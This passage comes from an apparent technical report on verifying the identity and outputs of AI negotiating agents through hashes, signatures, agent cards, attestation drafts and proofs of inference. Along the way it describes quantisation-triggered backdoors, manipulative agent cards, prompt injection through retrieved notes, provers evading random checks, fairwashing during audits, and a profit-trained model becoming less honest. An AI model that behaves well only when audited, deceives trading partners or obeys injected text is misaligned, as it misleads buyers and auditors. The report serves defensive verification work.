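If the supplier trained its own model and never shared it with anyone, the buyer's agent could learn nothing about the model from its hash at a first meeting, but could still use the hash to detect a later change. If the buyer has placed fifty satisfactory orders with an agent whose attested hash never changed, all fifty are evidence about the same weights. If the hash is different on the next order, that evidence may no longer apply.

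Large models take time to hash. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) puts the largest at over a terabyte and proposes hashing them on GPUs, because hashing time on an ordinary processor grows in proportion to file size. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, hashes each layer of a large model separately and combines the results in a Merkle tree, which hashes the hashes in pairs until one remains. Changing any layer changes that final hash.

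### Quantised copies, fine-tunes and adapters

Many people run a quantised copy of a model, which stores each weight in fewer bits, often 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on a smaller machine. The copy behaves much like the original but has a completely different hash, so a buyer's agent that has only the original's hash can't recognise the copy.

In principle, a verifier could quantise the original itself and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often this is possible. They write the quantised file as

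$$Q=T(W,\theta,C,M;\,E),$$

where $W$ is the full-precision weights, $\theta$ the quantisation recipe, $C$ the calibration data that indicates which weights matter most, and $M$ the parts of the file that aren't weights. $E$ is the environment, meaning the version of the quantising program, the compiler that built it and the type of processor. The environment matters because computers round their arithmetic. Some compilers merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. The tiny difference can lead the program to choose another scale for a whole block of weights, and the stored bytes change.

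Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded repositories of quantised models in GGUF, a popular file format, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. None of the 198 that actually contained GGUF weights recorded the build environment, and the format has no field for it. By contrast, volunteers can exactly rebuild over 96 per cent of the packages in the Debian operating system.

The missing information can often be recovered. Liu and Tsai studied four repositories and, using only what the publishers had disclosed, reproduced none of the common 4-bit files they tried. After they supplied two undisclosed settings, seven of eight quantised files matched bit for bit on standard PC processors, and five of eight on ARM processors. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical output on every platform they tested and made the model only 0.06 per cent worse at predicting text. An exact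 check therefore looks practical for recent models if publishers record how they made their files.

A verifier that accepts a copy merely close to its own may miss tampering. Liu and Tsai found that the variation between honest builds could conceal random tampering with up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, and that a targeted change escaped their statistical test altogether. A signature from whoever made the copy doesn't solve the problem, because a dishonest quantiser can sign a doctored file. Even an exact match doesn't show that the copy is harmless. Researchers have built models that seem harmless at full precision and misbehave once quantised, and a verifier who repeats the quantisation will reproduce the harmful copy. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7 per cent for attacks of this kind.

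Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples, also produces a new hash. It is a harder case because it is meant to change the model's behaviour, so knowledge of the original is a poor guide to how the fine-tuned model will behave. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* notes that every such transformation requires a new measurement and a new signature. The original developer can't vouch for what a fine-tuner did afterwards, so the fine-tuner has to supply its own evidence.

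An adapter is a small file of extra weights that a program applies to a model without changing the model's own weights, so a supplier could mislead a buyer with a true hash. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to bargain for profit, and it became less honest. A supplier could put similar training into an adapter and still truthfully report the hash of the original Qwen3-8B. The buyer's agent also needs the adapter's hash and an assurance that the program loaded nothing else.

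### What a signature on a model file adds

A hash doesn't identify who made the file, but a signature can. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing models. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the publisher hashes each file in the model's directory and signs the list of hashes. Publishers can sign with a key they keep or use a "keyless" method that ties the signature to an online identity.

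NVIDIA uses the specification to sign the models in its NGC catalogue, but an operator who downloads a model to serve to customers still has to set up verification by hand.

The signature mainly protects the supplier, which can use it to check that NVIDIA's files arrived intact. The buyer's agent never sees those files. Sharif notes that this kind of signing covers stored model files but not the model's outputs. A supplier could keep a correctly signed model on its disk and bargain using a different one.

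### Three different claims about a system prompt

A system prompt is much easier to judge than a weights file, because the buyer's agent can read it. Suppose the supplier's prompt includes the sentence "Use a disclosed ceiling only to choose which version of the part to offer." The supplier could support this text in three ways, each of which establishes something different.

It could publish a hash of the prompt in January and show the text in June. The buyer's agent could then confirm that this exact text existed in January, but not that any agent ever used it.

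The supplier could sign the text of the instructions. The signature would show that the supplier approved them, which could help the buyer in a later contract dispute. It would not show that the model is running on those instructions, because the supplier can sign one prompt and load another.

An attestation could also cover the prompt. The measured program hashes the prompt it loads, and the hardware signs that hash together with the program's measurement. The signed hash is evidence of which prompt is in use, and is as reliable as the hardware and the program that did the hashing. The buyer's agent must also know that the program adds no instructions of its own.

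The supplier may have good reason to keep its prompt secret, since the prompt might also tell the agent to accept no less than 40 dollars. An auditor could read the prompt and vouch for its hash. *The Prove-Transform-Verify (PTV) Protocol for Attested Agent Identity* (Damodaran, 2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof of a statement such as "the hash of the agent configuration matches an enrolled value". The buyer's agent would learn that somebody had approved the configuration, without seeing it. In a prototype, such a proof took about 187 milliseconds to make and under 5 to check. The buyer would be relying entirely on the approval, so it matters who gave it.

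#### Published prompts

Some AI developers publish the system prompts of their own chatbots. Anthropic has done so for its Claude apps since August 2024. xAI began publishing the prompts of its Grok chatbot in May 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt made Grok raise a political topic in unrelated answers. A buyer can learn little from these texts about a supplier's agent, even one built on Claude, because a company that builds on a developer's model writes its own prompt.

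A published prompt is also only a statement by the developer, and readers cannot confirm from a web page that the servers use it. If they ask the chatbot to repeat its instructions, the answer is a self-report that may leave out or invent parts. To verify that the servers use the published prompt, readers would need an attestation that covers it, such as the one described above.

### What agent cards carry

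The main format agents now use to introduce themselves contains very little of this evidence. It is part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that companies already use the protocol in production and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built it into their cloud platforms.

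An A2A agent describes itself in an agent card, a structured text file that its operator usually publishes at a standard web address. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, list the card's 14 fields. They include the agent's name, a description, its skills, its provider and the ways to contact it, but none is for a hash of the model or the system prompt. This fits the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which is designed to let agents cooperate without revealing their internal thoughts, plans or tools.

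The project released version 1.0, the first stable version, in March 2026, and Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) lists signed agent cards among its improvements. Ghumare (2026) explains how they work in *A2A v1.0*. Two files can hold the same information but have different hashes because their spacing or field order differs. The signer therefore converts the card to a standard form before signing it. The client converts the card it received in the same way, fetches the public key that the signature names and checks the signature. AG2's *Card signing*, the documentation of a framework for building agents, notes that the signature, unlike the protection of a secure web connection, stays with the card, so it still works after somebody has stored the card or passed it through a registry.

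A signature protects an A2A card from alteration, but the client still has to decide whether it trusts the organisation behind the key, as Ghumare's guide on the Agentic AI Foundation's website explains. The foundation, the industry body that now oversees A2A, describes signed cards as providing "cryptographic identity verification". The guide's description is better, because anyone can create a key and sign a card with it.

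Signing is also optional, so *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls the assurance a baseline that exists only where agents choose to sign. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF that expired in September, would let an agent reveal only chosen parts of a signed card, so it would not have to show all its abilities to every stranger.

A correctly signed card can still be false. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a legitimate provider can sign exaggerated claims about its agent, or text intended to manipulate the language model that reads the card. Such a card can influence the buyer's agent before it exchanges any messages with the supplier's. They built a filter that uses a language model to judge cards before an agent acts on them. With the best model, the filter caught 97.0 per cent of the manipulations they had planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7 per cent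 of harmless cards. On a separate set of invented cards, it caught between 25.8 and 92.3 per cent, depending on which of nine models it used.

Public cards are still rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. API Evangelist's *The A2A Standard* (2026) found cards from 65 of the 22,341 hosts in its catalogue, and software that follows the specification could read only ten of them. These searches miss cards that companies share privately with their partners, so the results don't contradict the Linux Foundation's account of production use. But a buyer's agent looking for an unfamiliar supplier on the open web will seldom find a usable card.

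### VET: an identity made from the configuration

Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, start from the fact that whoever runs an agent can also impersonate it. They cite cases in which developers did so for financial gain. Their research design, VET, gives each agent an identity document that lists its model and tools and specifies how to verify each one. The agent's identifier is a hash of the whole document:

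$$ID=H\big((\text{model},V_{\text{model}}),\,(\text{tool}_1,V_1),\,(\text{tool}_2,V_2),\ldots\big).$$

Each $V$ contains what a verifier needs to check outputs from its component, such as the public key of a notary that witnesses the agent's connection to a model provider. An agent card lists abilities, but a verifier can also use the VET document to check that an output came from the declared configuration. If the supplier switches its agent to another model or adds a tool, the identifier changes.

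Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that works this way. Their sample document for it names a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and the service's web address, and includes hashes of the code that formats requests and reads replies. It contains no hash of the model's weights, because OpenAI keeps those secret. VET assumes that the model provider supplies the model it advertises, so it guards against a dishonest supplier but not a dishonest model provider.

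VET also doesn't stop the supplier from holding back an honest agent's outputs or presenting old ones. The supplier could ask its agent for ten quotes and send the buyer only the highest, which would still be authentic. Grigor and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

### Agent Trust Infrastructure: checking the caller's configuration

In the Agent Trust Infrastructure design, each company runs its own certificate authority. The identity token this authority issues to an agent can specify the approved model, the approved tools and a hash of the approved system prompt. Every request from that agent must then carry a signed report of what the agent is currently running, and the receiving company compares the report with the token.

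*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* reports tests in a simulation of eight organisations. In one attack, somebody secretly replaced an agent's model. Without the configuration check, nothing stopped this in any of the 75 trials, because the replacement did the job it was given. In another attack, somebody altered the system prompt. Without the check, this failed only in the 27 per cent of trials where the model refused the new instructions. With the check, the system stopped both attacks every time.

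The perfect scores show little more than that the program could tell when two values differed. It simulated all eight organisations and compared their values directly, without any exchange of signed reports. It also checked an agent's configuration only when a request first entered the network. If that agent passed the request on, the program did not check the model or prompt of any later agent. The researchers have released software that performs the check between companies, but their results come from the simulation.

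The check is useful against an intruder or a rogue employee at an honest supplier, but it gives the buyer little protection against a dishonest supplier. The report comes from the supplier's own computer without secure hardware behind it, so a supplier that controls the computer can falsify it. The supplier's own authority also decides which prompt counts as approved, so an approved instruction to overcharge would pass.

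### The IETF drafts

The IETF's standard format for attestation claims, the Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711, 2025), has no claims specific to AI models. Several people have proposed additions or related protocols, including Trujillo (2026) in *Agent-to-Agent Trust, Identity, and Verifiable Provenance*. The four proposals below are individual drafts, not IETF standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and each revision expires after six months.

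| Draft | What an agent could show | What it leaves out | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messous | Hashes of its model and input policy; its owner and permitted services | System prompts, a possible later addition | Expired 27 August 2026 |
| Sharif | A signed chain from training data through weights and deployment to an output | Tests of behaviour | Expired 2 October 2026 |
| Damodaran | That it runs an authorised model and policy | Whether its behaviour has changed since enrolment | Expired 7 October 2026 |
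| Trujillo | That it comes from an approved template and has no more permissions than the agent that created it | Behaviour | Current until 1 March 2027 |

The drafts differ in whom the verifier has to trust. In Messous's design, the model's hash comes from the secure environment beneath the agent, not from the agent. An agent that uses several models lists each one separately, and by default the whole attestation fails if any model fails.

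Sharif's chain depends on the people who sign its links to make accurate statements. A developer's signature on a statement about its training data shows who made the statement, but not whether it is true. Under the draft, whoever quantises a model also reports how far each layer departs from the original, so that a verifier can reject large errors. Liu and Tsai object that a small, targeted change would pass this test.

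Trujillo deals with agents that create other agents. If the supplier's agent starts a helper to look up stock levels, a certificate would let others confirm that the helper came from an approved template and that nobody had widened its powers in the process. The template defines what an agent may do, such as reading data or creating helpers, but not which model it uses or how it will negotiate.

### What a true prompt leaves open

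Suppose the supplier's agent runs a well-known model from an independent data centre, and the attestation covers both the weights and a prompt that forbids using the buyer's ceiling to set the price. The buyer's agent has read the prompt and checked every hash. The quote still depends on everything else the model reads, including earlier messages, saved memories and documents it retrieves during the negotiation. For instance, the prompt might tell the agent to follow the supplier's current pricing policy. The sales department could then rewrite that policy without changing the prompt or its hash.

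Text that an agent retrieves can also contain instructions that compete with its prompt, which is called prompt injection. ATI's researchers tested this by hiding an instruction in a student adviser's notes. The attack failed in 51 per cent of trials with no defences and in 52 per cent with all the blocking checks switched on. The configuration checks made no difference because neither the model nor the prompt had changed. The choice of model made a large difference. Two of the five models never resisted the attack, while another resisted it 93 per cent of the time.

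Damodaran's draft acknowledges that its method has the same limit. The method doesn't detect prompt injection, fine-tuning after enrolment, or changes in behaviour after an agent condenses a long conversation to save space. Damodaran writes that if an agent's behaviour has changed in one of these ways, a valid attestation is a "false signal" that it hasn't. The draft recommends a fresh attestation for each important decision. This would reveal a newly loaded model or prompt if the attestation covers it, but not what the agent has read since it started.

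Finally, the model may not follow its prompt. In ATI's test of altered prompts, refusals were welcome because the new instructions were malicious. But a model can also fail to follow a legitimate instruction, especially if the conversation gives it reasons to do something else. For example, a model that has read the buyer's ceiling may let that number influence its quote even though the prompt forbids it.

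## How verifiable inference ties an output to a model

Inference means running a trained model, and verifiable inference is any method of showing that a stated model produced a stated output from a stated input. Without it, even if the buyer's agent knows which model and prompt the supplier's machine has loaded, a quote of 46 dollars could have come from a cheaper model or from a salesperson who typed over the reply.

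Outputs can also go wrong without fraud. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve the Kimi K2 model, in which some vendors' tool use was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to that of a reference version. It also mentions a bug in Anthropic's own service that made the model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, yet went unnoticed for weeks.

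### The exact claim

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. To write the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score and then picks one. Under greedy decoding, it picks the highest-scoring token. Otherwise it draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. The output therefore depends on the model's weights, the text so far, the rule for picking tokens and any random numbers used in the draw.

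Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, turns this into a statement precise enough to prove. (Solberg works at MoonMath.ai.) The statement has five parts,

$$(C_W,\ \text{policy},\ x,\ y,\ n_c),$$

where $C_W$ is a commitment to the weights $W$, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output and $n_c$ is a random number chosen by the client. The policy sets how random the choice of tokens is, how long a reply may be and which tokens end it. The statement is true if $y$ is exactly what the model with weights $W$ writes from $x$ under that policy, when its random choices come from the seed

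$$r=H(n_c\,\|\,C_W\,\|\,H(x)\,\|\,\text{policy}).$$

Without $n_c$, the supplier could run its agent under many seeds and send the highest quote. Without a rule for where the reply ends, the supplier could cut "46 dollars, or 44 for more than 500 parts" after "dollars", because the start of a genuine reply would also count as genuine. The prompt $x$ has to be the whole text the model read. If the supplier puts undisclosed instructions ahead of the buyer's message, its proof is for a different $x$, and the buyer's agent rejects the proof.

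A supplier can still refuse to answer until the buyer's agent sends a random number that suits the supplier. Solberg suggests that buyers' agents count refusals, or release the number only under an arrangement that obliges the supplier to reply.

### Why running the model again doesn't settle it

If the weights are public, the buyer's agent could repeat the calculation and compare the two replies, but they often differ even when the supplier is honest. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which Qwen-3-235B answered the same input 1,000 times under greedy decoding, which chooses tokens without randomness, and gave 80 different outputs.

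Rounding can make the same model produce different text from the same input. If a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 after each addition and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds up thousands of products at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests it is handling. When two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and the model then continues from a different text.

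None of this is truly random. Existing software removes much of the variation on fixed hardware, and a verifier that knew the chip, the software versions and how the server divided the work could in principle reproduce every rounding. But a buyer's agent rarely knows these details about a supplier's machine, so published methods either replace the model's arithmetic with a version in which every rounding is fixed or accept small differences.

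### Proving the whole computation

Solberg takes the first route. Sable converts a model into a version that uses only whole numbers and defines every rounding step, so the same input always gives the same output. The supplier has to serve this version. The supplier's machine then commits to all the intermediate numbers and proves that they satisfy the equations that define the model.

The verifier can check billions of equations without repeating them because random tests expose errors cheaply. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, describe a simple test of this kind, the Freivalds check. Suppose a server claims that multiplying the matrices $W$ and $X$ gives $Y$. The verifier picks a random vector $e$ and checks whether

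$$e^{\mathsf T}Y=(e^{\mathsf T}W)X.$$

This takes far less work than multiplying the two matrices, and if any entry of $Y$ is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.

Sable relies on a more powerful relative called the sumcheck protocol. The prover claims that a polynomial $g$ in $n$ variables, added up over all $2^n$ ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1, gives the total $c$. In each round it sends a short polynomial in one variable. The verifier checks this against the previous claim and replies with a random value for that variable. After $n$ rounds, the claim about $2^n$ terms has shrunk to a claim about $g$ at one random point. If the original claim was false, the last one is false too, except with a probability of at most

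$$\frac{nd}{|\mathbb F|},$$

where $d$ is the highest power of any variable in $g$ and $|\mathbb F|$ is the number of values the verifier can choose from. For a sum of about a billion terms ($n=30$) with $d=3$ and Sable's $2^{124}$ possible values, that is less than one in $10^{35}$. For the proof as a whole, Solberg arrives at an error of $2^{-103}$. The verifier doesn't have to take part live, because the prover derives the random values from a hash of its own earlier messages, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

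On one NVIDIA workstation GPU, Solberg proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds, for about 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. The cost is trivial for an order of 1,000 parts, but not for agents that exchange thousands of small messages. The proof is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. The verifier needs only the commitment to the weights, not the weights themselves, and anyone can recompute that commitment if the model is public.

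The whole-number version is a slightly different model. Its first-choice token matches the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. On two Qwen3 models, it scored up to 1.6 percentage points lower than the original on MMLU, a broad exam for language models. A buyer who relies on tests of the original would therefore want some of them repeated. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the whole model. For this reason, Solberg recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

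#### FlashProve

*AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, records that Anthropic had publicly committed to building a prototype of provable inference. Anthropic published one, called FlashProve, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that an output came unaltered from the claimed model. A routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might alter the tokens on their way to the user. Anthropic sells access to models, and two of FlashProve's developers are also affiliated with StarkWare and Succinct, companies that build cryptographic proof systems.

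According to Solberg, FlashProve handles Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights, about twelve times as many as the models Sable has proved. It also hides the weights, so a company could use it for a secret model. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. On one NVIDIA H100, proving a single token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds, and checking the proof takes about 21. Batching 24 prompts cuts the proving time to roughly nine seconds per prompt.

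By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the greedy choice after the given text, which could be the token with the price in it. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but accepts some tokens that greedy decoding wouldn't choose. Solberg adds that FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and that a reply cut short passes as a complete, shorter reply. Anthropic's team proved the protocol secure in Lean, a proof-checking language, but only tested the programs that implement it.

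Both systems greatly improve on what was possible recently. In 2025 Karvonen and colleagues repeated an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 18 days. That estimate was based on a separate proof for every token, whereas Sable proves the whole text in one pass. Sable is still 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than zkLLM, the system behind the estimate.

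A client that can take part in the computation can use a method that needs less computation overall. In *Maverick* (2026), which shares its name with the Llama model by coincidence, the server carries out the large matrix multiplications and the client checks the results using random projections of the weights, much as in the Freivalds check. The server does no extra work. For Llama 4, whose weights take about 400 gigabytes, the client stores 3.3 gigabytes. This method suits a company that rents a server better than an agent that receives a finished quote from a stranger.

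### Committing to everything and checking a sample

A prover can save work by committing to the whole computation and then proving only a few steps, chosen at random after the commitment. The commitment prevents the prover from changing any step after it learns which ones the verifier will check.

Suppose the supplier's machine commits to a computation of 1,000 steps, a fraction $f$ of which it has falsified, and the buyer's agent opens $k$ of them. Each opened step is honest with probability $1-f$, so

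$$P(\text{escape})\approx(1-f)^k.$$

If a tenth of the steps are false, the supplier escapes detection 12 per cent of the time when the buyer's agent opens 20 steps, and 1 per cent of the time when it opens 44. A supplier that runs a cheaper model throughout falsifies nearly every step, so a handful of checks will expose it. But if only one of the 1,000 steps is false, the supplier escapes about 96 per cent of the time even with 44 checks. That one step can change the price, because all the later steps can follow correctly from a wrong number. A more rigorous proof of each opened step doesn't help, since the buyer's agent probably never opens the false one.

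Lim and Yong, of TrueOpen, tested their system on Llama-2-70B. It divides a run into 163 chunks and always proves the first and last, which tie the computation to the prompt and the answer. In this test it also proved three of the other 161. The chance of catching a single false chunk among those 161 would be 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. With eight false chunks and 20 random checks, the chance rises to 66 per cent. If a supplier repeated the same single falsification in every conversation, it would take 37 independent audits to have an even chance of catching it and 160 to have a 95 per cent chance.

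Even with sampling, proving was slow. The five chunks took 1,259 seconds to prove, on a server with two terabytes of memory and no GPU, and 46.3 seconds to verify. Sable's complete proof of a model about half the size took less than a tenth of that proving time, although it used a GPU. The saving from sampling is clearer within a single system. On the much smaller TinyLlama, Lim and Yong proved seven of 47 chunks in 22 per cent of the time needed for all of them.

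The prover must have no influence over the sample. Lim and Yong found that if the choice of chunks depends only on the prover's own commitments, a dishonest prover can keep trying until the sample misses the false chunk, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small GPT-2 model. They therefore call for a random number from an outside source, issued only after a trusted service has recorded a single commitment for the request. Their prototype does not include that service. It also uses test parameters, and whoever generated them might be able to forge proofs.

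#### Lighter checks

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, drop the step-by-step proofs altogether. The prover commits to the activation of every neuron, the number that each small unit of the network computed. The verifier picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks for its activation $a_j$, together with those of the neurons that feed into it. It then checks that

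$$a_j=\phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}a_i\Big),$$

where the $w_{ij}$ are the committed weights and $\phi$ is a fixed function. Next it picks one of the feeding neurons at random, checks that one in the same way, and carries on back to the input.

The researchers first checked single neurons picked at random from the whole network. The activations of two different models tended to diverge only in the late layers, so a check in an early layer usually passed even when the prover had run a different model. A path from output to input always crosses the late layers and ends at the prompt, which the prover can't change.

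The method cuts proving time from minutes to milliseconds. In tests on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B, it always distinguished between two models that behaved very differently. Its formal guarantee covers only a server that substitutes a substantially different model. Anchuri and colleagues also tried several deliberate forgeries, and all of them failed, but this doesn't prove that no forgery can succeed. The openings reveal parts of the model. The researchers, three of whom are affiliated with the blockchain company Offchain Labs, suggest using the method where queries repeat or where a prover would be penalized if caught.

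A verifier can improve its odds of catching a small, well-placed change by choosing which parts of the model to check. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the verifier ranks the model's layers by how much they affect the output and concentrates its checks on the most important ones. For Llama 2, the method added 0.97 per cent to the prover's time, and verification took 0.12 per cent as long as inference. Baser and colleagues, some of whom work at Theseus AI Labs, report up to 48 per cent better robustness to tailored attacks than the best earlier method. The system still detects wrong outputs statistically, and it needs a trusted party to generate its parameters and destroy the secrets used to create them.

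### Comparing the reply with a trusted copy

A verifier with its own copy of the weights can feed the prompt and the finished reply into the model together and compute the scores at every position in one pass, instead of generating the reply again. Karvonen and colleagues say this is often three to five times faster.

In *VeriLLM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) build a network of computers that check one another in this way. The checkers compare randomly sampled internal values, allowing for rounding differences. The result is reliable as long as most of the checkers in the whole network are honest. Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Gradient, estimate that checking takes about 1 per cent of the resources needed for inference. Their formula sets this figure equal to the prompt's share of the whole text, which is 1 per cent only if the reply is 99 times as long as the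 prompt. If checking were three to five times as fast as inference, the figure would be 20 to 33 per cent, so 1 per cent looks optimistic for an ordinary exchange between two agents.

Another approach has the provider send a fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its reply. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) fits this fingerprint into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens and reports that the method detected unauthorised changes, including changes of numerical precision, with 100 per cent accuracy in its tests. Karvonen and colleagues disagree about precision, saying that the method's single threshold fails to detect small deviations such as quantisation. Their more basic objection is that a fingerprint shows that the model could have processed the text, but not that the model generated it, so a quote typed by a salesperson could receive a perfect score.

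#### DiFR

Token-DiFR, the main method of Karvonen and colleagues, checks the choice of words as well. Much of the software that runs language models picks a token by adding random noise to each score and taking the highest total. If provider and verifier agree on the random seed beforehand, the verifier knows the noise and can predict the token. Let $t^*$ be the token in the reply and $\hat t$ the token that the verifier predicts. The method measures

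$$\delta=\big(\ell[\hat t]+T\,g[\hat t]\big)-\big(\ell[t^*]+T\,g[t^*]\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the verifier's score for a token, $g$ the noise and $T$ the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. If the two tokens agree, $\delta$ is 0. If the token in the reply was a close second, $\delta$ is small, as honest rounding differences would produce. A large $\delta$ is suspicious.

More than 98 per cent of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible candidates. The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens and compares the average with the range measured on machines known to be honest. Within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the method detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest sample scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and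 1 is perfect. In a second version, the provider also sends compressed internal values. This version reached the same AUC level with two tokens, but like *TOPLOC* it doesn't check the choice of words.

Detection becomes harder when the verifier must accept several types of hardware. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from two kinds of NVIDIA chip, the method still caught large deviations in Qwen3-30B-A3B but had difficulty detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

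The provider does no extra work, but the verifier needs the weights, the full prompt, the seed and a set of honest runs. Greedy decoding removes the need for the seed, so anyone can already test a company that serves a public model, and Karvonen and colleagues did this with several providers of Llama 3.1 8B. The buyer's agent would find it harder to test the supplier's agent, because the supplier's prompt may be confidential. A single token also rarely provides enough evidence for a reliable verdict, so the method is much better at detecting a supplier that runs a cheaper model all day than one that changes a single price.

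### Testing a service from outside

A verifier that can only send prompts to a model through an API and read the replies can test whether they look as though they came from the advertised model. Karvonen and colleagues describe two such tests from 2025. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, checks whether replies from the API and from a trusted copy differ by more than chance would explain. Zhu and colleagues draw one reply per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy, then rank the API's reply among them by its probability under the local model. If both are the same model, every rank should be equally common over many prompts.

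These tests need no cooperation from the provider, but they assess the service over many queries and can't confirm that the model wrote a particular quote. A provider that only occasionally substitutes a cheaper model is also hard to catch. Anchuri and colleagues also mention fairwashing, in which a provider uses a biased model for customers and an unbiased one during an audit. In the example, a supplier that recognised test negotiations could quote fairly only in those.

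### Closed production models

Most commercial models have secret weights, run in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and follow prompts their customers never see. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), by an independent researcher, proposes a design for such models. Song objects that FlashProve, like other full proofs, covers a whole-number substitute for the model customers use. If a provider keeps running the original model, its replies will sometimes differ from the substitute's, and the provider then can't prove them even though it did nothing wrong.

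Song's design works in stages.

1. The provider publishes one commitment to its real weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens, with a proof that it formed the commitment correctly.
2. The model answers requests in the normal way while an added program records the numbers that pass between blocks of the computation.
3. After each reply, the provider commits to this record. A hash then selects random blocks and tokens, with expensive blocks more likely to come up.
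4. The provider proves in zero knowledge that each selected block gives the right result, within a tolerance for rounding.

Each check starts from the inputs the model actually used, so rounding differences don't build up from block to block and the tolerance can stay small. In tests on five models covering nearly four million blocks and rows of numbers, honest computation always stayed within that tolerance.

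The guarantee concerns proportions. With the default settings, an accepted reply may contain just under 50 per cent false computation, measured by cost, or just under 50 per cent substituted tokens. The number of samples follows from the escape formula. Song assumes a provider that can try $2^{64}$ times and wants its overall chance of success to be at most $2^{-40}$. When half the computation is false, 105 samples give

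$$2^{64}\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^{105}=2^{-41}.$$

The design takes 315 samples across three separate groups. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 per cent raises the total to 2,073 samples and requires about 6.6 times the proving work. Song defends the high default by arguing that common ways of saving money, such as sending a request to a smaller model, falsify nearly everything. But cheating for other reasons can involve tiny changes, and Song expressly excludes small changes to the output from the guarantee.

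That exclusion covers the most worrying case for the buyer's agent, in which a supplier runs the right model and changes only the price. The price may take up one or two tokens of a 300-token reply. The table compares how the methods would deal with this case.

| Method | What the verifier must hold | One altered price |
|---|---|---|
| Sable (Solberg) | Commitment to the weights; everything the model read | Caught |
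| FlashProve (Anthropic) | Commitment to the weights | Caught if the proof covers that token; the looser whole-reply setting may miss a plausible alternative |
| Lim and Yong | Commitments to the weights | A change to the finished reply is caught; one false chunk inside the model usually isn't |
| Token-DiFR (Karvonen and colleagues) | Weights, prompt, seed, honest sample runs | Uncertain |
| Tests through an API | A trusted copy, or replies from one | Missed |
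| FlashProve-Next (Song) | Commitment to the weights and hidden prompts | Not guaranteed |

FlashProve-Next is also at an early stage. Song took about 450 seconds on a GPU to prove each reply from Qwen3-0.6B, a model several hundred times smaller than the one FlashProve handles. A run on Qwen3-4B used only a few samples, and one on Qwen3-30B-A3B left the checked weights public. The mathematical argument that the newest version reveals nothing secret is still incomplete.

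### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof establishes a relation between a model, a text and a reply. It doesn't show when or where the model ran, or what else ran alongside it. Song describes the guarantee as possession of a record that fits the rules, whichever machine produced it, and Lim and Yong make a similar point about their own proofs. For example, the supplier might let a salesperson negotiate until the last round and use the model only for the message that requires a proof.

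The proof also doesn't show whether the supplier's instructions are acceptable. With Sable, the buyer's agent can read them because it needs the whole text to check the proof, but then the supplier can't keep a price floor in its prompt secret. FlashProve-Next hides the prompt, so the buyer's agent still has to trust someone who has read it, as it does when an attestation covers a secret prompt. Song also excludes the truth of tool results from the guarantee.

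A proof also doesn't show that the reply is honest. A supplier could prove that a reply came from Miceli-Barone and colleagues' profit-trained Qwen3-8B as easily as it could for the original model. If the trained model wrote "46 dollars is the lowest we can go" while its hidden prompt allowed 40, the proof would confirm only that the model wrote that sentence.

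## Proving that a model passed a test or ran behind a guardrail

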